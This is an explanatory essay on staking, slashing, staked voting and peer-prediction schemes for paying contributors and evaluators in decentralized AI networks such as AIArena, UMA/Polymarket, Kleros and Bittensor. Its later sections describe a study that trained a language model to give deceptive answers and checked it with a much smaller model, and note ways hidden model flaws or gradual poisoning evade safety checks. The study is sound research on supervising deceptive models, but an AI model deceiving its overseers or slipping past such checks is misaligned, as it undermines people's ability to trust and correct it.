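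A contributor with a bad score loses pay and a place in the next update to the shared model. This penalty suits a noisy measurement because an honest contributor with an unlucky sample loses some income but not a large deposit. But it makes the evaluator powerful, because contributors depend on its measurements.

AIArena, a platform developed with the company FLock.io, uses many evaluators and requires every participant to post a stake. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *AIArena* that between 30 April and 9 December 2024, the platform attracted 603 model builders, 1,051 evaluators and 63,265 delegators, who lend their stake to others for a share of the rewards. Participants worked on 16 tasks, and the evaluators submitted more than 2.2 million scores. On a task of turning questions into database queries, the winning model outperformed four standard models, with a loss of 0.080 compared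 with 0.322 for the best of the four.

These figures are weak evidence about slashing, because AIArena had no slashing rule. A builder's reward depended on the model's rank and the stake behind it, and an evaluator's reward depended on staying close to the stake-weighted average score. A builder accused of stealing a model lost his reward to the challenger unless he could prove that he had trained it. The platform also ran on a test network, where participants did not risk real money.

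### Slashing rates without trials

Federated learning also combines contributions from many participants, but each trains on private data that never leave their device. Nobody else can repeat the training to check it, so designers often rely on committees whose members combine the updates and lose stake for misconduct.

In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025) propose taking 30% of a committee member's stake for a false proof of how the updates were combined, 20% for favouring particular contributors when recovering lost data, and 10% for preventing a round from finishing. They say their work is a design without an implementation, and they leave adversarial tests for later. They cite a 2024 survey of 135 papers on blockchain-based federated learning, which found that fewer than five systems had moved from proof of concept to sustained operation at a meaningful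 scale.

*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) sets penalties between 10% and 100% of the stake for a network that trains specialist models. In the paper's analysis, honesty is more profitable if the slashed stake plus the future earnings a cheat gives up are worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose a participant has staked $1,000, faces a 50% penalty, earns $10 a round, and values each round's earnings 1% less than the previous round's. By cheating, the participant would lose $500 of the stake and future earnings worth $990, so honesty is more profitable if the gain from cheating is below $1,490.

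However, this assumes that he is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 10%, his expected loss is only $149. If he can also return under a new name, he keeps most of his future earnings, and the expected loss falls to about $50. Kim and Park have tested whether their code applies the penalties as intended, but not whether the penalties deter attackers on a public network.

In *DICE*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a system that penalises staked evaluators who cause conflicts in committee votes. Their experiments on image and language models show robust resistance to malicious participants. Such experiments can show that a protocol withstands the attacks its designers thought of, but testing whether a particular slashing rate is high enough would require letting strangers try to profit from beating the system, with real stakes at risk.

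### What a passed check leaves open

Passing one of these checks shows that a computation matched the client's order, but not that the order was safe. Verde does not check the starting model or the training data. If somebody has tampered with the data, a provider who trains on it faithfully passes, and one who removes the harmful examples loses the dispute. TOPLOC confirms which model produced an answer, but that model may be dangerous. Gauntlet also measures the result, but a contribution can improve a model's predictions and still give it a hidden flaw.

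Onobhayedo and Oamen add a separate safety test. A committee checks each combined model for toxic language, leaks of personal data and unfairness, and if the model fails, nobody who contributed to that round gets paid. This ties pay to safety, but honest contributors lose their pay along with whoever caused the problem. Onobhayedo and Oamen also acknowledge that a patient attacker could change the model's behaviour gradually while staying below the test's thresholds.

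Other systems leave slashing decisions to people, who can judge conduct that no calculation could settle. MAGNET relies on a panel of staked notaries for disputes. Inference.net's *Security Overview* describes a trial version of its network for running AI models, which uses worthless test tokens. One group of designated authorities can freeze an operator's account, and at least a day later another group can slash it. The listed grounds include "malicious job processing" and misrepresenting hardware. Operators can submit evidence in their defence, but they must trust the authorities to judge it fairly. The slashed stake goes to accounts that the network controls.

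Inference.net also exempts delegators' money from slashing. This protects people who had no part in an operator's misconduct, but it makes the operator's stake look larger than it is. An operator with $1,000 of his own and $99,000 from delegators appears to have $100,000 at stake, but can lose only the $1,000 and any earnings he hasn't yet collected.

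## Staked votes on disputed facts

When no program can establish that work was bad, a project has to rely on people's judgement. It can appoint the judges itself, as Inference.net does, or it can let token holders or jurors vote, in which case it takes stake from those in the minority. These voters may be as anonymous as the contributor they judge, and there is usually no ground truth to check their votes against.

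Buterin (2014) set out the idea in *SchellingCoin* while looking for a way to tell blockchain programs the price of ether in dollars. He imagined two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. The list contains 100000 and seven numbers that look arbitrary, such as 14237 and 59049. Most people pick 100000 because they expect the other prisoner to pick it. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Buterin argued that the truth is the strongest Schelling point for a factual question, because strangers can match each other by being honest but can't easily agree on a particular lie.

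In Buterin's scheme, everyone submits a sealed price and reveals it in the next block. The program sorts the prices and pays everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Buterin thought a group with 49% of the votes could probably break the scheme by announcing a false price in advance, since others would copy it for fear of not being paid. He thought a group with 1% could not, and left open how large a share would be enough. Voters who would profit from a different price could also shift their answers slightly and still get paid.

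The payment does not depend on the truth, so voters expect to profit from honesty only if they think most of the others will be honest.

### Who judges and what they lose

Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to blockchain programs, relies on a fixed set of reporters for each price. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, explains that such networks typically take the median of the reports. If four reporters say about $2,000 and a fifth falsely says $9,000, the median is still about $2,000. Under the staking rules Chainlink introduced for its ether price, reporters could lose part of their stake if the price stopped updating for too long. A program can check how long ago the price was updated, so the penalty needs no judge or appeal, but this check can't show whether the price was wrong.

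Honest reporters can pass on a manipulated price. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a working paper on about 16,000 five-minute bets on bitcoin's price that were settled using Chainlink's figures. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before bets settled, and estimated that this trading moved about $1.28 million from ordinary bettors to more sophisticated ones over two months. Slashing the reporters would not have helped, because they had reported the market price correctly.

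UMA, another oracle, accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it, much as Truebit does with computations. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events. After an event, a proposer names the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can dispute the outcome within two hours. If nobody does, it stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of UMA's token. A bet on activity in wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor reached this stage in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

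Token holders vote by commit-reveal over 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the losing answer lose some of their stake, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Each token carries one vote, and Polymarket can't overrule the result. The paper reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed.

Augur, an older prediction market, makes each successive challenge more expensive. A reporter backs an outcome with a bond, and a challenger must put a larger one on a different outcome. If each side must double the other's total, stakes that start at $1,000 reach about $1 million after ten challenges. The losing side forfeits its bonds to the winners. If the bonds pass a set size, Augur's token splits into a separate version for each outcome, and holders must choose which to keep. The people who buy and sell the tokens then settle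 the dispute, because they decide which version is worth anything.

Kleros instead draws a jury. According to *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar court on another blockchain, people stake Kleros's token in a specialised court, and the more they stake, the more likely they are to be drawn. Jurors in the majority share the fees and the minority's stakes. If three jurors each stake $50 and one dissents, the other two get $25 each on top of their fees. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so three jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. If someone acquires most of the token, the last resort is to split it.

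Larger juries protect against an attacker with a minority of the stake. If he holds 30% and everyone else votes correctly, his chance of controlling the jury is about 22% with three jurors, 5% with 15 and 1% with 31. If he holds 60%, his chance rises from 65% with three jurors to 87% with 31.

It is hard to say how often Kleros juries are right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured their error rate, so it was only a conjecture that jurors converge on the truth. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) reported that Kleros had settled more than a thousand disputes, which shows that people use it but not how accurate it is. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* acknowledges that votes in an early pilot were visible while voting was still open, so the last jurors could have copied the others.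 A better study would slip in cases with known answers and count the mistakes.

### A bribe that can cost nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that can change the result of such a vote at no cost to the briber. Suppose 99 voters each stake $100 on a question whose true answer is No. Voters in the majority earn $10, and those in the minority lose their stake. A briber promises $111 to everyone who votes Yes and ends up in the minority.

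| Your vote | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | +$10 | −$100 |
| Yes, without the promise | −$100 | +$10 |
| Yes, with the promise | +$11 | +$10 |

With the promise, voting Yes pays better whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes Yes, Yes wins, nobody is in the minority, and the briber owes nothing. At most 49 voters can be in the minority, so he needs to show that he could pay 49 × $111, or $5,439. He can lock that sum in a blockchain program and take it back after he wins. In Buterin's original version, voters have no stake to lose, so the promised payment only has to exceed the usual reward, P, by a tiny amount, epsilon.

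The a16z formula for the cost of corruption doesn't apply to staked votes on disputed facts, because it assumes that the system slashes attackers even when their attack succeeds. If the majority decides who was wrong, the system slashes the honest voters instead when an attack succeeds.

The bribe works only if voters hear about it, trust it and care about nothing but money. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness in theory and has survived anyway, possibly because enough participants are altruistic.

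Appeals make the bribe harder to carry out because Kleros pays jurors according to the final outcome. A juror who takes a bribe in the first round loses if a later jury reverses the decision. But if jurors expect the briber to win the last round, they have a reason to side with him from the start. Buterin therefore thought corrupting thousands of rounds might cost little more than corrupting one. He preferred larger deposits that voters forfeit when a vote is close. The briber then needs more money to make his promise believable, though he still gets it back if he wins.

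Secret voting gives only limited protection against bribery. Commit-reveal hides votes only until voters reveal them, and this briber pays after that. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) proposes also hiding who the judges are until they have voted, but says this makes bribery harder, not impossible. A briber could still publicly offer to pay anyone who turns out to have been a judge. Truthcoin, an early design, keeps votes anonymous. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* explains that voters can then promise to join an attack but vote honestly, and collect a larger reward at the attackers' expense. However, a system that slashes minority voters has to link each vote to a stake without letting the voter prove to a briber how he voted.

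Buterin (2015) notes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attack costs nothing if the attacker is large enough to succeed. Splitting the token addresses this problem because it may leave the attacker holding tokens that nobody wants. But a split duplicates only the token. If $10 million in bets is waiting for the result, the dollars can go to only one side. A split also requires every holder to choose a version, so a project can't use it for routine disputes, and it helps only if outside buyers can tell which version is truthful.

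### Polymarket's contested questions

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. It resolved to Yes although the two countries had not reached an agreement. *Accord* attributes the result to one participant with about 25% of UMA's voting power. Polymarket admitted the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

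A larger dispute followed over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *SoK* describes the trousers as matching, while Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that some people did not count the outfit as a suit because it lacked matching pieces or a tie. About 93% of the votes were for "No Suit", and the market resolved to No on 8 July with a trading volume of $242 million, according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The large majority is weak evidence that No was right, since anyone who expected No to win had a reason to vote for it.

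In August 2025, UMA restricted who could propose outcomes on Polymarket to 37 approved addresses, though anyone could still dispute them (Catenaa, *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes*, 2025). The restriction was meant to prevent hasty proposals by inexperienced users, and it did not address the concentration of votes that had decided the minerals market.

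*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reported that there had been more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by May, already more than in all of 2025. The ten largest wallets cast over half the votes in most disputes, according to a summary of the investigation by The Defiant (2026). At least 60% of active voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the result.

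UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that voters want an honest system because manipulation would make their tokens worthless. But the tokens aren't worth much compared with the bets. Barron's (2026) put their total value at about $46 million, so someone with 5% would hold $2.3 million. If a bad ruling cut the price by a tenth, that holder would lose $230,000, so a $500,000 bet would be reason enough to vote dishonestly. *SoK* gives 65% of the tokens as enough to carry a vote. At the $46 million valuation, that share would cost about $30 million, although buying so many tokens would push the price up.

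A $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran went into dispute in June 2026. The two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). If the $345 million is trading volume, it overstates what an attacker could win, because the same dollar can change hands many times.

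Whoever writes a market's rules can have more influence on the outcome than the voters. In another market, traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026, and they disagreed about whether a sale counted if the company disclosed it only after the deadline. Polymarket issued a clarification on 1 June, and the vote upheld No. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that one trader, who said he had lost $500,000, argued that UMA's voters had to follow Polymarket's rules even if they found the outcome ridiculous. If he was right, honest voting could not protect traders from a change in the rules.

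Many disputes seem to have an answer that an outsider can find. Wen and colleagues gave five language models 259 disputed questions and let them search for information available before each vote. The best model agreed with UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time. This measures agreement, not accuracy, since matching a bad ruling would also count as agreement. Models were much worse at predicting which questions would lead to disputes. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a project can't rely on a model to spot bad wording in advance.

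### Slashing the auditors of AI reasoning

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies staked voting to AI. Its system checks the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before it answers. The system splits the reasoning into segments and sends each to programs, language models or human auditors, who vote by commit-reveal. A later *TRUST* paper (2026) extends the design to model leaderboards, data annotation and the governance of AI agents.

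Each human auditor has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which rises with correct votes and falls with wrong ones. A correct vote earns R. A wrong vote costs P if the system slashes it, which happens with probability

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r),

and otherwise costs nothing. An auditor with error rate ε can therefore expect to earn (1 − ε)R − εpP per segment.

Huang and colleagues give an example with a reward R of 6, a penalty P of 8, and a slashing probability p between 20% and 50%. If an honest auditor is wrong 30% of the time, her reputation settles at around 0.7, so p is 29% and she earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.29 × 8, or about 3.5 per segment. Even with the worst reputation, which raises p to 50%, she would earn 3.0.

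These rates also reward people who do no work. Huang and colleagues note that 70–85% of reasoning segments are typically correct (the table assumes 80%), so an auditor who approves everything will usually be right.

| Auditor | Correct votes | Chance of slashing after a wrong vote | Expected pay per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with 30% errors | 70% | 29% | 3.5 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 35% | 1.6 |
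| Approves everything | 80% | 26% | 4.4 |

Guessers lose money in the paper's own profit curves, so the curves presumably rest on other assumptions. Huang and colleagues suggest planting segments with known errors to catch auditors who approve everything. At these rates, about one segment in eight would need a planted error just to bring such an auditor down to the honest auditor's 70%. A heavier penalty for missing a planted error would reduce the number needed.

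All of this assumes that the correct votes are known. Without ground truth, the system can only compare votes with the majority, so it can penalize the votes the project needs most. Suppose our honest auditor finds a subtle flaw that she expects the others to miss. If she reports it and they outvote her, she loses 2.3 on average, whereas approving the segment earns her 6.

Appeals can make this worse. If each auditor has only a 40% chance of recognising a subtle flaw, a panel of three gets it right about 35% of the time, and a panel of 31 only about 13%.

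Majorities in the paper's tests were often wrong. On 200 examples with known answers, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, against 68.7% for a simple majority of language models. When the experimenters flipped a fifth of the votes, TRUST's accuracy fell to 63.4%. A system that slashed people based on these verdicts would often slash those who were right. A trial with 15 doctoral students went better, but it covered only ten maths problems.

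Most voters may not be honest even when the truth is obvious. *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024) reports an experiment in which everyone knew what had happened, but people routinely misreported it when they could profit from it. The paper also shows in theory that consensus can fail even if some participants are forced to tell the truth.

### Which AI disputes suit a vote

A vote works best when every juror can see the same evidence and compare it with a rule written beforehand. "Did this output contain a customer's home address?" is a good question for a jury, because jurors can read the output and expect others to reach the same answer. "Was this output harmful?" is riskier, because jurors may have to guess what the others mean by "harmful".

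Even a narrow question needs careful wording, as "suit" and "permanent" showed. The project should set the rules before anyone stakes. It should also keep people with an interest in the result off the jury, although it can't do this reliably when accounts are anonymous, and limit the value of each dispute to what the jurors' stakes can protect. *SoK* recommends adding an "unverified" outcome to markets that may lack a reliable source. An AI project could do the same and slash nobody when the jury chooses that outcome, so jurors don't have to pretend to be sure.

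"Is this model safe?" is a poor question for a staked vote. The answer depends on how people will use the model and on behaviour that tests may not have revealed. Jurors who can't determine the answer themselves will try to guess how others will vote, using cues such as the developer's published test results or the model's reputation. If one juror discovers a hidden behaviour that the others can't reproduce, she has to risk her stake to report it.

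A project could break the question into smaller ones, such as "Did the model refuse all 50 requests on this list?" A jury can answer that, but a model that refuses all 50 may still comply with a harmful request that isn't on the list. Some evidence may also be too dangerous to show a jury. If the dispute is over whether a model gave working instructions for a weapon, the project would have to send those instructions to anonymous jurors.

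## Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other

A jury can spend days on one dispute, but many AI projects need evaluators to score thousands of outputs a day. These projects usually have no ground truth to compare the scores with, so they may pay evaluators for agreeing with each other, even though evaluators can agree without doing any work.

Suppose evaluators label AI outputs as safe or unsafe, and 80% of the outputs are safe. Evaluators who read carefully label 90% of the outputs correctly and make mistakes independently of each other. Two careful evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the project pays each of them $1 per agreement, they each earn an average of 82 cents per output. Two evaluators who label everything safe without reading it always agree, so they each earn $1 per output.

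An evaluator can be better off not reading the outputs even when all her colleagues are careful. Careful evaluators say "safe" 74% of the time, so if she always says "safe", she earns 74 cents per output on average. Reading would earn her 8 cents more, so it isn't worthwhile if it takes more than 8 cents' worth of effort.

Paying for agreement works even worse when problems are rare. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, an evaluator who sees an output that looks unsafe can expect a careful colleague to agree only 36% of the time. She earns more by calling it safe, even though reports of unsafe outputs matter most to the project.

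### Subtracting agreement that needs no work

Peer prediction is designed to pay evaluators only for agreement that comes from looking at the item. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a version in 2005 that turns each report into a forecast of what another evaluator will say. In the example with 80% safe outputs, a report of "unsafe" becomes a forecast of a 65% chance that a colleague will say "unsafe", while a report of "safe" becomes a forecast of a 12% chance. The project then pays for the forecast's accuracy, using a formula that pays most on average when the forecast matches the true probabilities. An evaluator who thinks an output is unsafe therefore does best by saying so, provided the others are honest. But to calculate the forecasts, the project must already know how common unsafe outputs are and how accurate its evaluators are.

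Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) avoided this requirement by comparing reports on several items, and Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended their method to more than two labels. An evaluator's score is

(agreement on the same item) − (agreement across different items).

If two evaluators each label 74% of items "safe", their labels for two unrelated items match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.62. Careful evaluators agree on the same item with probability 0.82, so they score 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20 on average. Evaluators who always say "safe" match every time, whether the items are the same or different, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

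This also fixes the incentive to hide rare problems. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, an evaluator who reports one has a 36% chance of agreement, and the project subtracts 14%, the share of all labels that are "unsafe". She expects to gain 0.22 points by reporting the output and to lose 0.22 by calling it safe. However, careful work now scores only 0.06 points on average because most outputs are safe, which leaves evaluators little to distinguish. The project has to pay more than three times as much per point to reward the same effort.

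A project could use these scores to slash evaluators, but a single item is too little evidence. In the original example, a careful evaluator loses a point on about 11% of items through bad luck. Over 100 items, her total score averages about 20 points, with a standard deviation of 6, while the total for someone who flips a coin averages zero, with a standard deviation of 7. Slashing everyone with fewer than 10 points would catch about nine in ten coin flippers and everyone who always says "safe", but it would also slash about one in 25 careful evaluators.

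### A shortcut that everyone can use

Evaluators can defeat the subtraction by all running the same cheap model. Suppose the model labels 74% of outputs safe, as careful evaluators do, but its labels are unrelated to which outputs are safe. Its users agree on every item and score 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, nearly twice as much as careful evaluators. If they labelled half the outputs unsafe, they would score 0.50. They could do this without a model by labelling every output with an odd serial number unsafe. Evaluators who use a model don't have to conspire, because they may have chosen the same one independently, like the staking agents discussed earlier.

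*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that better formulas can't eliminate the problem. In its example, students grade each other's essays and can see an essay's length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If payment depends only on the grades, and grading by length produces the same pattern of grades as grading by quality, both must earn the same, even though grading by length takes less effort. So under any rule that works without advance knowledge of how the grades are distributed, there are situations where everyone is better off using the shortcut.

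Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction in 2014 and found that participants colluded on answers that conveyed no information. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also cite three studies in which people reported truthfully. The theory allows for both outcomes, because each person's best response is to do what the others do, whether they report honestly or agree on an uninformative answer.

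### Spot checks without peer comparison

A project that can get trusted labels for some items doesn't have to rely on agreement. Gao and colleagues propose scoring spot-checked items against the trusted label and paying a flat amount for the rest. Let p be the chance of a spot check and c the cost of careful work. If careful work scores h on average in a spot check and the best shortcut scores l, then careful work pays when

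p(h − l) ≥ c.

In the running example, suppose a point is worth $1, careful work costs 5 cents an item, and the trusted labels are always right. With the same subtraction as before, careful work scores 0.26 in a spot check, and a cheap model whose answers are unrelated to safety scores zero. Checking about 20% of items is therefore enough to cover the cost of careful work, whatever the other evaluators do.

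Using peer prediction on the unchecked items increases the number of checks needed. Careful evaluators would earn 26 cents on each checked item and 20 cents on each of the rest, minus the 5 cents that careful work costs them. Evaluators who share the cheap model would earn nothing on checked items but 38 cents on each of the rest. For careful work to pay as well as the shared model, the project would have to check about 53% of items.

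Gao and colleagues prove that flat pay needs no more checks than any widely applicable peer prediction method they knew of. Two of them had already used flat pay with spot checks in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well. But their comparison requires honest reporting to be the most attractive arrangement for the whole group. A project confident that its evaluators won't settle on a shortcut could manage with fewer checks. They also ignore the cost of rewards, which is reasonable when the rewards are grades but not when they are money.

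Here too, a larger stake can make up for less frequent checks. At $10 a point, checking 2% of items is enough, but a careful evaluator would still lose $10 on about 6% of checked items.

Peer prediction may still be worthwhile if trusted labels are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for comparing peer prediction with checking evaluators' work against trusted labels. A value of 1 means that a method motivates evaluators as well as checking every item would, and 0 means that it does no better than paying them at random. A project could then compare the cost of peer prediction with the cost of hiring experts to achieve the same effect.

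### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of model A's answer to a question, both before and after reading model B's answer. Model B's score is

log P(A's answer | B's answer) − log P(A's answer).

B can be scored without anyone knowing the right answer. If reading B's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, B scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 10% instead, B scores about −0.69.

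In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

Peer prediction had the greatest advantage over direct judges when the evaluated models were much stronger than the model checking them. Direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Peer prediction took about 20–80 hours on one chip to evaluate a pair of models on 37,000 questions, compared with 10–30 hours for a direct judge evaluating one model.

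These results are less encouraging for a project that can't identify its contributors. In the training experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive. An anonymous contributor could supply three of the four and have them all tell the same lie, which might then predict the other answers best. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a participant who deceives alone, and leave collusion largely to future research. When participants have different background beliefs, the theorems also require a large and diverse pool, which a thousand accounts running the same model would not provide.

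### How Bittensor pays evaluators

Bittensor pays evaluators for agreement on a much larger scale, with real money. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or training a shared model, as the Templar subnet does. Contributors called miners do the work, and evaluators score the miners. Holders of Bittensor's token, TAO, can delegate their stake to an evaluator, who by default keeps 18% of the resulting income.

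Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formulas that turn scores into payments. Let Sᵢ be evaluator i's share of the stake and Wᵢⱼ the score that i gives miner j. Each evaluator's scores add up to 1.

1. The consensus score Cⱼ is the highest score that evaluators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave miner j that score or a higher one.
2. The network cuts any score above the consensus down to it, leaving Kᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ). This is called clipping.
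3. Miner j's rank is Rⱼ = Σᵢ SᵢKᵢⱼ, and its share of the miners' income is Iⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₘ Rₘ, where the sum covers all miners.
4. Evaluator i's new bond with miner j, a claim on part of the evaluators' income, is SᵢKᵢⱼ / Rⱼ. The bond that counts, Bᵢⱼ, is typically 10% the new bond and 90% the previous one.
5. Evaluator i's dividend, as a share of the evaluators' income, is Dᵢ = Σⱼ BᵢⱼIⱼ.

These are the default settings. Subnets can soften the penalty for high scores by basing the bonds partly on the unclipped scores.

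If scores stay the same for long enough, the bonds settle and Rⱼ cancels out. An evaluator's dividend is then proportional to its stake multiplied by the total of its scores that survives clipping. Suppose three evaluators score two miners, X and Y:

| Evaluator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | Total after clipping | Share of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 42% |
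| Ben | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 41% |
| Cleo | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 17% |

The consensus is 0.5 for both miners. Ben matches it exactly and earns the most for each token staked. Cleo earns 30% less than she would if rewards were proportional to stake, even if she is the only one who noticed that X is cheating.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, proves that matching the consensus raises an evaluator's dividends. If the other evaluators' scores stay fixed, her new bond with a miner has the form x/(x + a), where x is her stake times her score and a is the sum of the same product for everyone else. This fraction grows with x, so raising her score increases her bond until the score reaches the consensus. Any excess adds nothing to the bond, and because her scores must add up to 1, it would have earned more on another miner.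 The proof assumes that her own scores don't change the miners' incomes, which is roughly true for an evaluator with a small stake.

The formulas reward agreement even when it takes no work. If every evaluator gave all miners the same score, they would all match the consensus. Because evaluators divide a fixed pool, each would receive the same dividends as if they had all worked equally well, and would save the cost of working. Their main reason not to do this is that the token might lose value if the subnet produced nothing useful.

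The consensus limits what a dishonest minority can gain by overrating its own miners. But Bittensor's simulations suggest that an attacker with 40% of the stake, whose miners do 30% of the useful work, could gain a majority over time if honest evaluators' scores vary a lot. Luus, Steeves and colleagues had put the share of useful work needed at 25% in *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, the paper behind the design. Dishonest scores are harder to distinguish when honest ones vary.

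### Copying and sealed scores

Opentensor observed that some evaluators copied other people's published scores instead of doing their own evaluation. The most profitable method is to copy everyone at once. *The Weight Copying Problem*, a Bittensor guide for subnet owners, explains that large copiers did this by submitting the stake-weighted median of the published scores. Honest evaluators usually differ a little from the median, so the copiers earned more per token than any of them. Higher returns also attract delegators, which gives copiers more influence over the consensus they are copying.

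Bittensor uses a commit-reveal scheme to discourage evaluators from copying each other's scores. Evaluators submit sealed scores, which the network opens automatically after a set number of rounds, each lasting about 72 minutes. A copier then sees only old scores, which may no longer match the consensus.

Opentensor's proof that this makes copying unprofitable covers only an artificial case, where the right scores switch at random between two sets and old scores are wrong half the time. A more informative simulation used about two days of data from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added an imaginary evaluator with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest visible consensus.

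The copier earned less per token than the median evaluator in 20 of the 30 subnets when scores stayed hidden long enough. In the other ten, it earned more even when scores stayed hidden for almost a day. Its earnings did not fall below 82% of the median in any subnet. A copier who instead delegated to an honest evaluator would keep 82% after an 18% commission, so copying remained the better choice in every subnet.

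The copier did best in subnets where honest evaluators differed most from the consensus. Independent judgement may also be most valuable in these subnets, because the answer isn't obvious. Concealment for about six hours provided most of the benefit, and longer delays make it harder for new miners to earn recognition before the network removes them.

Bittensor's guide, last updated in August 2026, acknowledges that concealing scores doesn't deter copying if miners' rankings hardly change, because the old scores are still accurate. Copying does little harm while the rankings are right, but a miner who has earned a good score can later switch to a cheaper or more dangerous model. If most evaluators are copying, they will keep rewarding that miner until somebody checks its current work.

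Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed a further measure, liquid alpha, which changes how quickly bonds adjust for each miner. In a simulation where one miner's quality jumped sharply, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of dividends from 0.71% to 0.53%. After a small jump, the reduction was only 6%, and a few rounds later liquid alpha began to help the copier. On historical data from eight subnets, it allowed concealment to be two to eight rounds shorter and still make copying unprofitable. The data excluded subnets where neither liquid alpha nor concealment was enough.

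### What an evaluator can lose

Bittensor's documentation calls its penalty for excessive scores "slashing", but the penalty only reduces an evaluator's bonds and dividends. None of the formulas takes away tokens the evaluator has staked. Its share of the total stake falls only because other evaluators earn more and their stakes grow faster. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* states that an evaluator and its delegators also keep their stake if the evaluator loses its seat on the root network, where holders can stake TAO without choosing a subnet.

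Bittensor's evaluators therefore risk their future income but not their principal. Suppose an evaluator has staked $1 million of its own money and earns 10% a year. If it submits scores as unpopular as Cleo's for a month, it loses about $2,500. Anyone who would gain more than that from false scores could afford to cover the loss. The evaluator could lose more if the token's price fell, but honest holders would lose money too.

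This limit also makes spot checks harder to use. Opentensor suggested occasionally testing evaluators on items with known answers, with a penalty for failure inversely proportional to how often the tests occur. If one round in 100 contains a test and skipping a round's work saves $100, the penalty has to be at least $10,000. That is more than the evaluator in the example earns in a month, so the network would have to withhold its income for longer or take part of its stake. Opentensor left this idea and a proposal to use Shnayder and colleagues' peer prediction method for later work, and neither appears in the formulas Bittensor now documents.

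### Who controls the consensus

Even a perfect rule for following the majority gives bad results if a few people control the majority. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed nearly 6.7 million daily wallet records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to set the consensus.

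Both authors work for FLock.io, the company that helped develop AIArena, so they have an interest in showing a competitor's weaknesses. The figures are striking partly because they include miners, who need little stake. Among evaluators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. Wallets are also an imperfect measure of control, because one person can own several and one evaluator's stake can come from thousands of delegators.

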